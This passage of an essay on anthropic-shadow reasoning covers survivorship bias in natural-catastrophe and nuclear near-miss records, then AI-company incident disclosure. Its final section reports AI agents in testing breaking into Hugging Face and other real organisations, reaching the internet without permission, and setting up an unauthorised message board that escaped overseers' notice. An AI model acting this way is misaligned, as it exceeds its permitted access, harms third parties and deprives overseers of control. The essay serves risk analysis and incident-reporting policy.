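(chance of becoming observers by now, given survival) × exp(−μt)

For natural disasters, the first factor does not depend on the extinction rate μ, so it does not affect how well the evidence supports one rate over another. The remaining factor, exp(−μt), is the likelihood that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used before they made any correction. Their original limit of one in 14,000 a year therefore stands, however long observers take to evolve. On Thomas's analysis, they did not need their argument that a rigid timetable is implausible.

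The 2005 bound changes more. Tegmark and Bostrom took the existence of observers as given and used only the date of the Earth's formation as evidence. If we also count that no vacuum decay has reached us in 13.7 billion years, the 95% lower limit on the average time between events rises from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years. Their method, designed to avoid the anthropic shadow, therefore made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

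### Self-sampling and self-indication

The comparison between Jacob and Jill is imperfect because eruptions on Earth affect how many people will ever live, while nobody's existence depends on whether Jacob's coin lands heads. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a blog post on the anthropic shadow, illustrates this with the doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be a billion or a trillion, and you learn that you are roughly the 46 millionth. A random human is a thousand times as likely to have that exact position if the total is a billion, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end early.

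Under the *self-indication assumption*, our existence is also evidence that many observers exist. If totals of a billion and a trillion humans start out equally likely, this evidence makes a trillion a thousand times as likely as a billion. Learning your position in the birth order brings the odds back to even, so the doomsday argument fails.

Both assumptions have strange consequences, and Thomas prefers not to rely on either. He argues instead that our confidence in an event should normally match its known chance, however the event would affect the number of people alive later. Otherwise, ordinary reasoning about coin tosses would be in doubt. Thomas expects this step to be controversial, so it matters whether a reader who rejects it can still argue for the shadow.

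In the simplest cases, neither assumption restores the effect. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* considers a world that passes through one dangerous period, modelled on the Cold War, in which the chance of extinction is either 99% or 10%. If both are equally likely at first, someone alive afterwards should favour the lower figure by 90 to one under either assumption. The two assumptions can disagree only if the remaining possibilities have different numbers of observers, and here every world with survivors has the same population.

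Trammell, commenting on Rose's post, worked through a similar case. The yearly risk is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability, and the world lasts at most two years. Under both self-indication and self-sampling, someone alive in the second year should put the chance of the higher risk at 5/14, or 36%. If a third year is possible, self-indication still gives 36% but self-sampling gives 40%. Trammell attributes the gap to the doomsday argument, because people in the second year are a larger share of all observers if the world tends to end early. Lukas Finnveden added that Jill would have to make the same adjustment if she used self-sampling with the same reference class. The adjustment therefore cannot come from Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

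### Assumptions that would rescue the shadow

Someone could defend the argument by insisting that our existence is never evidence of anything, because we could not have observed our own nonexistence. Jack would then ignore life's survival and look only at the eruptions, which favour P = 1/2 in the earlier example, and the full factor of 5.5 would return. But Jill has no reason to ignore Jack's survival, so they would disagree about the same volcanoes despite knowing the same facts.

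A less drastic rescue assumes many planets and a very narrow reference class. Suppose that the universe contains 10,000 planets like Jack's and that P is *the same on all of them*, either 1/2 or 1/11. Vacuum decay might be like this, since its rate would depend on the laws of physics. After eleven generations, some planets will almost certainly still have inhabitants whichever value is correct. If you treat yourself as randomly chosen from the observers alive in that generation, your being there is unsurprising, and you learn nothing about P from having survived.

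The next table shows the odds for an observer in the eleventh generation who finds exactly one eruption, if the two values of P were equally likely at first and no planet's history lasts longer than eleven generations.

| Assumption | Odds |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| Self-sampling from all observers | 13 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| Self-sampling from observers in the eleventh generation only | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |

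Sampling from all observers weakens the evidence that survival provides but does not come close to removing it. Only the last row supports the anthropic shadow, and only because it leaves out everyone who lived in the first ten generations. It is hard to see why they should not count. Outside a toy model, it is also unclear which observers to include. Counting everyone on planets as old as the Earth could give a different answer from counting everyone whose species has existed for 200,000 years.

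Trammell doubts that anyone endorses a rule of this kind, and Finnveden found no argument for one in the 2010 paper, which does not mention reference classes. Scott Alexander was more sympathetic and thought some strangeness about reference classes might be unavoidable in any theory of this sort. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than the original argument, which presented the bias as a plain fact about historical records.

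A mixture of safe and dangerous planets does not support the anthropic shadow argument either. Most inhabitants of planets with quiet histories would be on safe planets, as in the example of 20,000 planets. Such a mixture probably describes asteroid risk better than the risk of vacuum decay, because the number of asteroids differs between solar systems.

### The Earth and other planets

The anthropic-shadow argument is stronger when it concerns planets in general, because the Earth, as a sample of planets, really is like David's centenarians. Ćirković's 2007 paper was mainly about whether the Earth's history of catastrophes is typical. In the example of 20,000 planets, the average value of P is about 0.30, but almost everyone alive to study the question lives on a planet where it is 0.09. They would be right about their own planet but wrong to assume that others were equally safe.

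Ćirković therefore recommends studying other solar systems directly. Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star, may have about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it as the Sun does. Any planets there probably suffer far more impacts, which we could not have learned from studying Earth's craters.

The distinction also answers Alexander's question about fine-tuning. Most planets cannot support life, and we explain our presence on one that can by pointing out that we could not have been anywhere else. Alexander asked why similar reasoning doesn't change our estimates of risk. Trammell answered that the Earth's long record makes it more likely that the Earth is hospitable, but that it would be a mistake to conclude the same about other planets.

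### Work since Thomas's reply

No published rebuttal of Thomas seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although several papers address the underlying question. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the logic of observer selection applies to anything that has passed through an uncertain selection process, and that treating observers as a special case hides assumptions and bypasses established probability methods. This fits well with Thomas's view that Jack should reason like someone tossing a coin.

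*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) considers whether the existence of life can be evidence or must be assumed from the start. It argues that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why life exists. The paper's argument about physics depends on rejecting the view that our existence needs no explanation, so a reader who holds that view could still defend the anthropic shadow.

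*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that many authors still think our existence should tell us very little about how common life is in the universe. It also describes a third approach, full non-indexical conditioning, which uses everything a person knows, including details of their own life. On a single planet, this approach would not support the anthropic shadow, because a person with exactly Jack's memories is more likely to exist if eruptions seldom kill everyone.

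*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which estimates how many civilisations the galaxy should contain, shows how hard it is to ignore survival in practice. The paper states that life's progress on Earth from primitive to intelligent forms allows no "meaningful deductions" about how likely that progress was. It then concludes that life is resilient, because volcanoes, meteorites and climate changes have caused several mass extinctions without ending all life, and sets the chance of extinction at each stage to 10%. That conclusion treats survival as evidence, as Thomas recommends for the Earth, but the paper applies it to the rest of the galaxy, where the warning about survivors still holds.

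## How much can survival bias the nuclear near-miss record?

A full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could list the near-misses that preceded it, so any anthropic shadow over the nuclear record is partial. *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, an essay on disasters and survivorship, cites estimates that an all-out war with today's arsenals would kill around 70% of humanity. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post on mutually assured destruction, suggests that histories without a nuclear war are overrepresented among people alive today by roughly the ratio of the present population to the population a war would have left.

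Survival could bias estimates of the incident rate λ or the escalation probability p. The effect on λ is small and easy to calculate, so the main disagreement is about p.

### The number of near-misses

Suppose again that incidents follow a Poisson process with rate λ and that each escalates independently with probability p. The incidents that end peacefully then follow a Poisson process with rate λ(1 − p), whether or not any others escalate. With Wildeford's p of 5%, people with a peaceful history would see, on average, only 5% fewer incidents than the full rate implies. A forecaster who knows of ten incidents would correct for this by dividing by 0.95, which gives 10.5.

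Survival bias has no further effect on the count, even if a war would leave nobody alive. Secrecy can remove far more incidents. If declassification took 25 years on average, 61% of the incidents from 1995 to 2022 would still have been secret in 2022.

The correction is larger for more dangerous incidents. Suppose a period produces, on average, ten incidents that each have a 5% chance of causing war and one that has a 50% chance. Histories of that period in which no war occurs contain an average of 9.5 of the milder incidents and 0.5 of the more dangerous one. The record is only 9% too short, but anyone who added up the risks of the incidents in it would get 0.73 expected wars instead of 1.0.

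### Is the peace since 1945 evidence of safety?

Some people doubt that the absence of nuclear war shows the risk was low, because we would be looking back on a peaceful history however dangerous the Cold War was. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book that analyses the death tolls of past wars, takes a milder view. It treats survivorship bias as negligible before 1960, because no earlier conflict was likely to affect all of humanity, and as considerably higher since then.

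In *Anthropics made easy?*, Armstrong takes the opposite view, that surviving the Cold War is ordinary evidence that it was less dangerous. Five of the seven people Armstrong asked at or around an effective altruism conference disagreed. Armstrong thinks they confused two probabilities. Anyone discussing the Cold War today must have survived it, so the probability of survival *given the discussion* is 1. Forecasters need the probability that the Cold War was safe *given survival*, and survival makes it more likely that it was safe. Thomas makes the same argument about supervolcanoes.

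Two people who know the same history have no good reason to disagree about the risk of nuclear war, even if a war would have made one of them less likely to exist. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war anthropics* disagrees, arguing that the peace is real evidence but weaker for some people than for others. Someone whose family has always run a shop in Washington would probably not exist if there had been a nuclear war, while a New Zealander might. The commenter concludes that the peace is weaker evidence for the Washingtonian, who should distrust the New Zealander's testimony as if it came from a drug company that hides bad results. The comparison fails because the New Zealander, unlike the drug company, would have reported a bad result, in this case a war, as readily as a good one.

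Even Turchin (2022), who defends the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, treats the absence of nuclear war as evidence. Turchin compares average waits of 10, 100 and 1,000 years for a nuclear war and prefers 100. If the average wait were 10 years, the chance of 75 years without a nuclear war would be about one in 1,800, which nearly rules that wait out. Turchin rejects 1,000 years because it would be odd to find ourselves so early in such a long period, a form of the doomsday argument. The absence of war alone favours 1,000 years over 100 by about two to one.

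### How much evidence is left if a war kills most observers?

A second illustration compares the hypothesis that the chance of a nuclear war since 1945 was 60% with the hypothesis that it was 10%. Avoiding nuclear war had a 40% chance under the first and a 90% chance under the second, so the absence of one favours the 10% hypothesis by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1.

Now suppose that there are many worlds like ours, all with the same chance of war, w, and that you are a random person alive today in any of them. If a war leaves a share s of the observers there would otherwise have been, the fraction of observers who find themselves at peace is

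(1 − w) / (1 − w + ws)

When s is one half, this is 57% in the dangerous case and 95% in the safe case, a ratio of 1.66 to 1. The last column of the table shows what a forecaster should believe if they started with even odds.

| Share of observers a war leaves | Odds for the safer world | Chance that the risk was 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
| Half | 1.66 to 1 | 38% |
| 30% | 1.40 to 1 | 42% |
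| 10% | 1.14 to 1 | 47% |
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The evidence disappears only in the last row. The 30% row corresponds to a war that kills 70% of the population, which could then recover or shrink further over the following decades.

The 10% row depends on a stricter definition of who counts as an observer. Turchin would include only "qualified observers", people able to understand the anthropic shadow, and a war would hit the cities with the big universities hardest. Another commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in anthropics. But survivors can notice that there has been a nuclear war without that interest, so it is hard to see why only people who have it should count.

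Every row below the first also depends on sampling only from people alive now, the narrow reference class that few philosophers defend. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds stay at 2.25 to 1 no matter how many people a war would kill.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reports Michael Vassar's related point that if survivors rebuild after a nuclear war, a typical observer in a dangerous world should live after one and find traces of it. By the formula above, this holds only if w exceeds 1/(1 + s), which is 67% if a war leaves half of observers and 77% if it leaves 30%. When w is above that threshold, even someone who accepts the weighting should be surprised to find no traces of a war.

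*"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, the essay that gives the 70% figure, also simulates this effect in 100,000 worlds. The worlds face disasters that kill between 2% and 100% of the population, each with a 1% chance a year. The average observer's history shows survivable disasters at close to their true rate, because populations grow back. When severe disasters can do lasting damage to growth, the average observer sees the worst survivable ones at about half their true rate. The simulation uses the same fixed rates in every world, so it shows what observers typically see but not what someone unsure of the rates should infer.

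### Dynomight's revolvers

Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that the possibility of not existing is a distraction. Suppose that in October 1962 you gave the Cuban missile crisis a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war and expected such a crisis in 4% of years, which makes the risk of war 1% a year. Sixty-two years then pass without a war, which had a 54% chance of happening if you were right. Dynomight argues that the dispute over whether to lower the estimate comes down to how confident you were in it to begin with.

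Dynomight compares this to a dinner party at which every guest has to fire a revolver at their own head. In one version, a gun that doesn't fire must be empty, so survivors can safely bet that theirs is. In the other, the guests know that every gun has bullets in half its chambers, so they learn nothing from surviving and still have a 50% chance of dying next time. The advice to the remaining guests would be the same if everyone fired into the ground and went home if their gun went off, or if they drew marbles from a bag instead.

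In Dynomight's calculation, the peaceful years lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk more when the forecaster is less certain of it. A forecaster who is confident that the risk is 1% lowers the estimate only to 0.986%, while one who thinks it could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, with an average of 1%, lowers it to 0.637%.

If both starting opinions are beta distributions, the usual choice for such problems, the broad one is equivalent to having observed about 109 years with one war, and the narrow one to about 4,400 years with 44 wars. Nobody has as much evidence about nuclear war as the narrow one implies, so Dynomight seems right to prefer the broad one.

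The argument is especially convincing for a war that leaves survivors. If we apply the observer weighting to the broad prior and assume that half of observers survive a war, the estimate falls to about 0.72% instead of 0.637%. The dispute about observers therefore changes the answer by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the choice of prior changes it by 0.35. The two would matter about equally only if a war left no survivors.

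Dynomight recommends only a small reduction, because 62 years is not long. Research on conventional wars supports this caution. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates how long the relative peace since the Second World War must last before it can be clearly distinguished from a lucky run at an unchanged rate of war. If large wars keep starting every 12.8 years on average, it would take about another century. Even with no large wars after 2003, that would shorten by only a few decades. Those wars leave plenty of observers, so anthropic effects don't explain why the evidence is weak.

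### Can near-misses reveal a shadow?

Turchin proposes using the frequency of near-misses to measure the shadow, and cites unpublished work by Sandberg and colleagues on the same idea. The test again relies on an industrial ratio, so our history looks luckier the more near-misses there have been without a war.

Turchin counts about 15 publicly known nuclear near-misses in 75 years, or one every five years. With 100 near-misses per accident, there would be a war every 500 years, so Turchin finds little sign of a shadow. If half the near-misses are secret and the ratio is 50 to one, there would be a war every 125 years. Turchin then divides 125 by 75 to get a shadow of 1.66. (The match with the odds in the table is a coincidence.)

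That division seems to be upside down. A longer average wait for a war makes 75 years of peace less surprising, but it makes Turchin's number larger. The first set of assumptions would give 500/75, or 6.7, even though Turchin rightly sees little shadow there. The chance of 75 years of peace is a better measure. It is 86% under the first set of assumptions and 55% under the second, so neither needs a shadow to explain the peace. Turchin's earlier essay assumed more secrecy, and its summary reached the opposite conclusion. The test's result therefore depends mostly on the forecaster's assumptions about secrecy and the industrial ratio.

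### Luck, a low p or loose definitions?

A forecaster can instead start with judgements about individual incidents. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a 2021 conversation between the podcaster Julia Galef and the philosopher Toby Ord. Galef would have given many of the near-misses a 25% chance of ending in war, but together these estimates made the lack of a war very surprising, so she began to doubt them. Ord agreed that such estimates can easily go wrong. The post objects that an anthropic shadow would produce exactly this pattern, in which the probabilities look reasonable individually but too high together.

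Overestimated probabilities would produce it too. Take ten incidents and three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Chance of war in each incident | Chance of no war |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 25% in all ten | 6% |
| A low p | 5% in all ten | 60% |
| Loose definitions | 25% in two, zero in eight | 56% |

Peace is about ten times as likely under either of the last two explanations as under luck. If a war leaves half of observers alive, the weighting reduces this ratio to about seven to one. Under the luck explanation, 89% of the people alive today in such worlds would then be living after a nuclear war, so we would have to be among the other 11%.

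*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* adds that appealing to our own existence doesn't tell a surprised forecaster whether the peace was a coincidence or their model of the risk was wrong. It also points out that anyone who uses observer selection to explain why there was no third world war has to explain why the first two happened.

We can't tell from the number of incidents whether p is low or the definitions are loose, because the average chance of war is 5% in both cases. We can tell only from details, such as whether another officer would have made Petrov's decision. The distinction matters a great deal for prevention, because with loose definitions nearly all the danger comes from a few cases, but it hardly matters for a forecast that counts future incidents in the same way.

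The absence of small nuclear wars is better evidence against luck than the absence of large ones. Hellman gave the first use of a nuclear weapon in a crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. If that is right, at least half of all first uses would have left almost everyone alive to record them, and there have been none since 1945. In the worst case for this evidence, full-scale war kills everyone, so we can count only histories without one. If each of ten incidents had a 25% chance of leading to nuclear use, between 7% and 21% of those histories would contain no nuclear use. With a 5% chance each, between 63% and 77% would. The absence of nuclear use is therefore still 3.6 to 8.7 times as likely with the 5% chance as with the 25% chance. This argument does not work if any nuclear use would inevitably become a full-scale war.

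## What do AI companies disclose about their own near-misses?

No AI accident has killed enough people to make witnesses scarce, so survivorship has hardly distorted the record of AI incidents. The gaps come from secrecy and from companies failing to notice what their own systems have done. Outsiders are in some ways worse placed than historians of nuclear weapons, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not private companies, and no 25-year rule will open a company's files. But an AI system that misbehaves can leave traces on other people's computers, where its developer doesn't control the evidence, as happened in July 2026.

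### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model had carried out the attack.

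On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

The breach described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) did real but limited damage, so it counts as a near-miss only relative to a worse outcome. The report calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

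Hugging Face, the victim, published details of the hack sooner than OpenAI, the company responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compares Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with the short update OpenAI had added to its statement. OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at a security conference on 5 August. It published its full technical report, which Fortune (2026) describes as a 37-page post-mortem, on 26 August, 36 days after admitting its part.

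### What OpenAI had already seen

The August findings moved the start of the story back by two months. The main dates are:

- **12 May:** an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal server, the beginning of an unauthorised message board
- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity
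- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the server failed, then rebuilt it and resumed testing
- **10–13 July:** the agents broke into Hugging Face
- **19 July:** another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem at least three times before the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call on 27 June traced an alert to agents using a message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of this in May.

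Sagan's archives also held warnings that were easy to overlook, but at OpenAI the information was only weeks old and the people who needed it worked for the same company. Incident logs are of limited use if each team keeps its own. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally.

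OpenAI's first statement said that its security team discovered the activity internally. This was true, but the decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The statement also did not mention the warnings from May and June. In late July The Decoder could report only that at least a week had passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. The gap was almost ten weeks, counting from the first message on the board.

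Those earlier warnings were near-misses in the ordinary engineering sense, like the Concorde's burst tyres. The public learned about them because a breach followed and OpenAI investigated it. If the agents had stopped in June, the 27 June alert would probably still be an entry in an internal log.

This kind of disclosure biases the escalation probability p upward. Suppose a company has 100 alerts as serious as that one, and one of them leads to a breach. If the company describes alerts only in its reports on breaches, every publicly known alert will have led to a breach, although the true rate is 1%. This bias runs in the opposite direction from the supposed anthropic shadow.

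### Incidents that nobody noticed

A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't detected. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for incidents it had missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets with no connection to the internet, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

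The earliest of the incidents dated from April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Neither they nor Anthropic knew about the incidents before the review, so their disclosure probability d was close to zero, and no reporting law would have raised it.

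Anthropic found everything within about a day of starting to look. This is encouraging, because a company's logs are much easier to search than a government's paper archives. It also means d depends on whether a company looks, and Anthropic looked because OpenAI had gone public.

The search covered only one kind of test. In October Anthropic described other unintended activity by its agents but did not name the websites involved. According to a New York Times report quoted in Willison (2026), the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

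Anthropic's figures are unusual because they include the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The UK government's AI Security Institute also published both numbers after its own tests in late July, which Willison summarises. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, or about one for every six.

These rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, but they measure different things, so comparing them would tell a forecaster little about the models. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into someone's system. The institute also counted failed attempts, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

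### How the other cases came out

Willison, a software developer, has kept a running list of cases in which a model affected real systems during training or testing. The list and the companies' own statements show that companies seldom disclosed these cases unprompted.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | The victim announced a break-in | 16 July, with OpenAI's role following on 21 July |
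| Three Anthropic incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's statement | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July | The institute published a report | Early August |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Date not announced | A news site reported it and Meta confirmed it | 5 August |
| Three Google incidents | May | A newspaper reported them and Google confirmed them | 18 September |
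| OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, a public software library | May | Outside researchers published a report | September |
| OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's websites | From 12 May | The Wikimedia Foundation investigated | Early October |

At least four of the seven rows concern activity that began before July, and the public knew about none of it at the end of June. A count by date of publication rather than occurrence would show a sudden outbreak in the second half of 2026, although the problem had been going on since at least April.

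The delays in the table range from a few days to about five months. These are very short by the standards of nuclear history, but the record is too recent to contain a delay of ten years. The range also leaves out any incidents from 2025 that are still secret, just as a 1990 list of nuclear near-misses would have left out the Soviet submarine.

The rows are not independent either. The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, and one more from OpenAI, all happened in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the Google cases involved the same security issues as the others. That makes at least eight incidents at four companies with a common cause. A forecaster could count them separately or as one, as with the three false alarms that a faulty chip produced in 1980.

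The disclosures were also linked. OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic then notified Irregular of its findings. Irregular says all the relevant companies had been told by late July. Google may therefore have learned about its own incidents partly because Hugging Face's monitoring had detected another company's. If one of the early steps had not happened, several of the incidents found later might still be unknown.

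### Google's reason for staying silent

Google had known about its three incidents for about seven weeks when the Wall Street Journal reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. Google's reason, as quoted by Willison, was that the Gemini model had caused the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real. Google did contact the affected organisations.

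This is close to a definition of a near-miss. A company that applies the rule consistently will publish its accidents but not its near-misses. Anthropic used a lower threshold, since in one of the three cases it published, the model also stopped once it identified its target as real. Comparing the two companies' public records before September would have made Google look safer, although the difference was in what they chose to publish.

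Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than companies that don't cooperate. The Chatham House researchers made the same complaint on behalf of open governments. Events in the summer of 2026 gave companies some reason to believe the warning. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August in a statement that an NPR reporter, Huo (2026), called "very brief and vague". Two days later a US senator, Blunt Rochester (2026), wrote to Meta's chief executive expressing serious concern about the company's safeguards.

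The subpoena could also reveal information that OpenAI has not published. A subpoena is the closest thing outsiders have to a freedom-of-information request, but investigators seldom issue one until they know that something has happened.

OpenAI's list of incidents grew in stages, much as the Pentagon's list of weapons accidents did. On 28 July the company said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach, but mentioned a few accounts that its models had accessed during other tests. In early August it described two incidents in tests run by outside organisations, and on 16 September it disclosed six more. Outside researchers and the Wikimedia Foundation found others. A company's early statement that its review found little else is therefore weak evidence that few other incidents occurred.

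### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena, who wrote soon after OpenAI's admission, point out that all three laws define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
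- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring

The first three categories require actual harm, so they exclude near-misses. For a catastrophic risk, the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

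The fourth category does not require harm, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach arguably met the first condition, because OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not deception. It was unclear from the facts then public whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

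The condition about catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The August findings may have weakened that argument. OpenAI wrote that highly capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions no human had directed, which sounds like evidence of greater risk. But a company can call an event a warning without conceding that it meets a legal definition.

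The incidents at Irregular fit the fourth category even less. Anthropic's models, for example, reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open, and did not have to deceive their developer to use it.

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a company to report an incident only if it is already known to have involved deception or increased risk, which officials often cannot determine until they have investigated. Even a required report need contain little more than a date and a short summary.

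California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's was due to follow in January 2027. In California, companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office must publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027, so the state has not yet had to produce an official count. Because of how the law defines an incident, a first summary that listed none would be almost no guide to how many near-misses there had been.

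The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta declined. Signatories must send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office by a deadline that depends on the kind of incident their model led to.

| Outcome | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
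|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying duties in August 2026, a few weeks after the breach.

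The Hugging Face breach looks much more like a "serious cybersecurity breach" than like anything on the American list. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report under the European rules would have been due by 25 July. However, those rules apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, and most of the intrusion was carried out by an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July and its updates mention its board committee, a security firm and two research groups, but no report to a regulator. If OpenAI did send one, it would have gone to officials in confidence and not appeared in any public count.

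The 27 June alert would probably not have required a report under any of these rules. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and none of the rules clearly covers that.

### Should near-miss reports be voluntary?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, thinks companies should generally share near-misses through voluntary channels (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 12 May 2026).

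The forum distinguishes incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, in which companies and others continually exchange what they have learned. It argues that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with minor cases, and that companies would interpret vague ones differently, making their reports impossible to compare. It also worries that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem could require them to report it to the government or expose them to penalties and lawsuits.

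The Defense Atomic Support Agency's long list of mostly minor nuclear incidents shows that these concerns are reasonable, but a higher threshold would also have excluded some of its most useful entries.

The forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. A failure in a company's own testing arrangements might fit under weaknesses or dangerous capabilities, but neither category's description explicitly includes it. The forum says that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't say how many reports its members have exchanged.

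The incidents at Irregular were a natural test of voluntary sharing, because four members of the forum used the same contractor and had the same problem. The available accounts describe no warnings between them before July. Anthropic began its search after reading a public statement, and it could not have warned anyone about incidents it had not found, even under a legal duty to report. OpenAI's case better supports the critics, because one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and neither the law nor the voluntary agreement got this information to other companies in time to help.

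Arnold and Llerena want laws to make companies report any incident that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that harmed nobody. To make this easier, companies could submit most reports at regular intervals instead of within days, and could anonymise and combine them. They also warn that if a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it can avoid reporting by looking less carefully.

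Both sides want confidentiality, time for analysis and protection for companies that come forward. They disagree mainly over whether a company may decide to say nothing. The critics seem to have the stronger case on serious near-misses, given how the Google incidents became public. Neither proposal would help forecasters much by itself, because companies could share every near-miss with one another, or with a state agency, without raising d.

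### What outside reviewers see

A company can also let independent reviewers examine its records. After the breach, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to do so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they state that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

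According to Fortune, OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the breach but excludes three earlier events: a team noticing the message board in May, the alert of 27 June and the handling of the incident on 5 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

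### What incident databases count

The best-known public tally of AI incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project. Stanford University's annual AI Index report uses this database and gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%.

The database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, but its editors work mainly from news reports and other public accounts. Victims of fraud with faked videos or of bad chatbot advice can talk to a journalist, while a failed containment test inside a company has no victims to do so. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April but could not have entered the database then, because nobody knew about it.

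The 55% increase could therefore have several causes. More people used AI in 2025, and journalists wrote about it more. Volunteers may also have submitted more reports. Because the known count reflects λd, not just λ, the rate of serious incidents inside AI companies could have fallen, or risen by much more than 55%.

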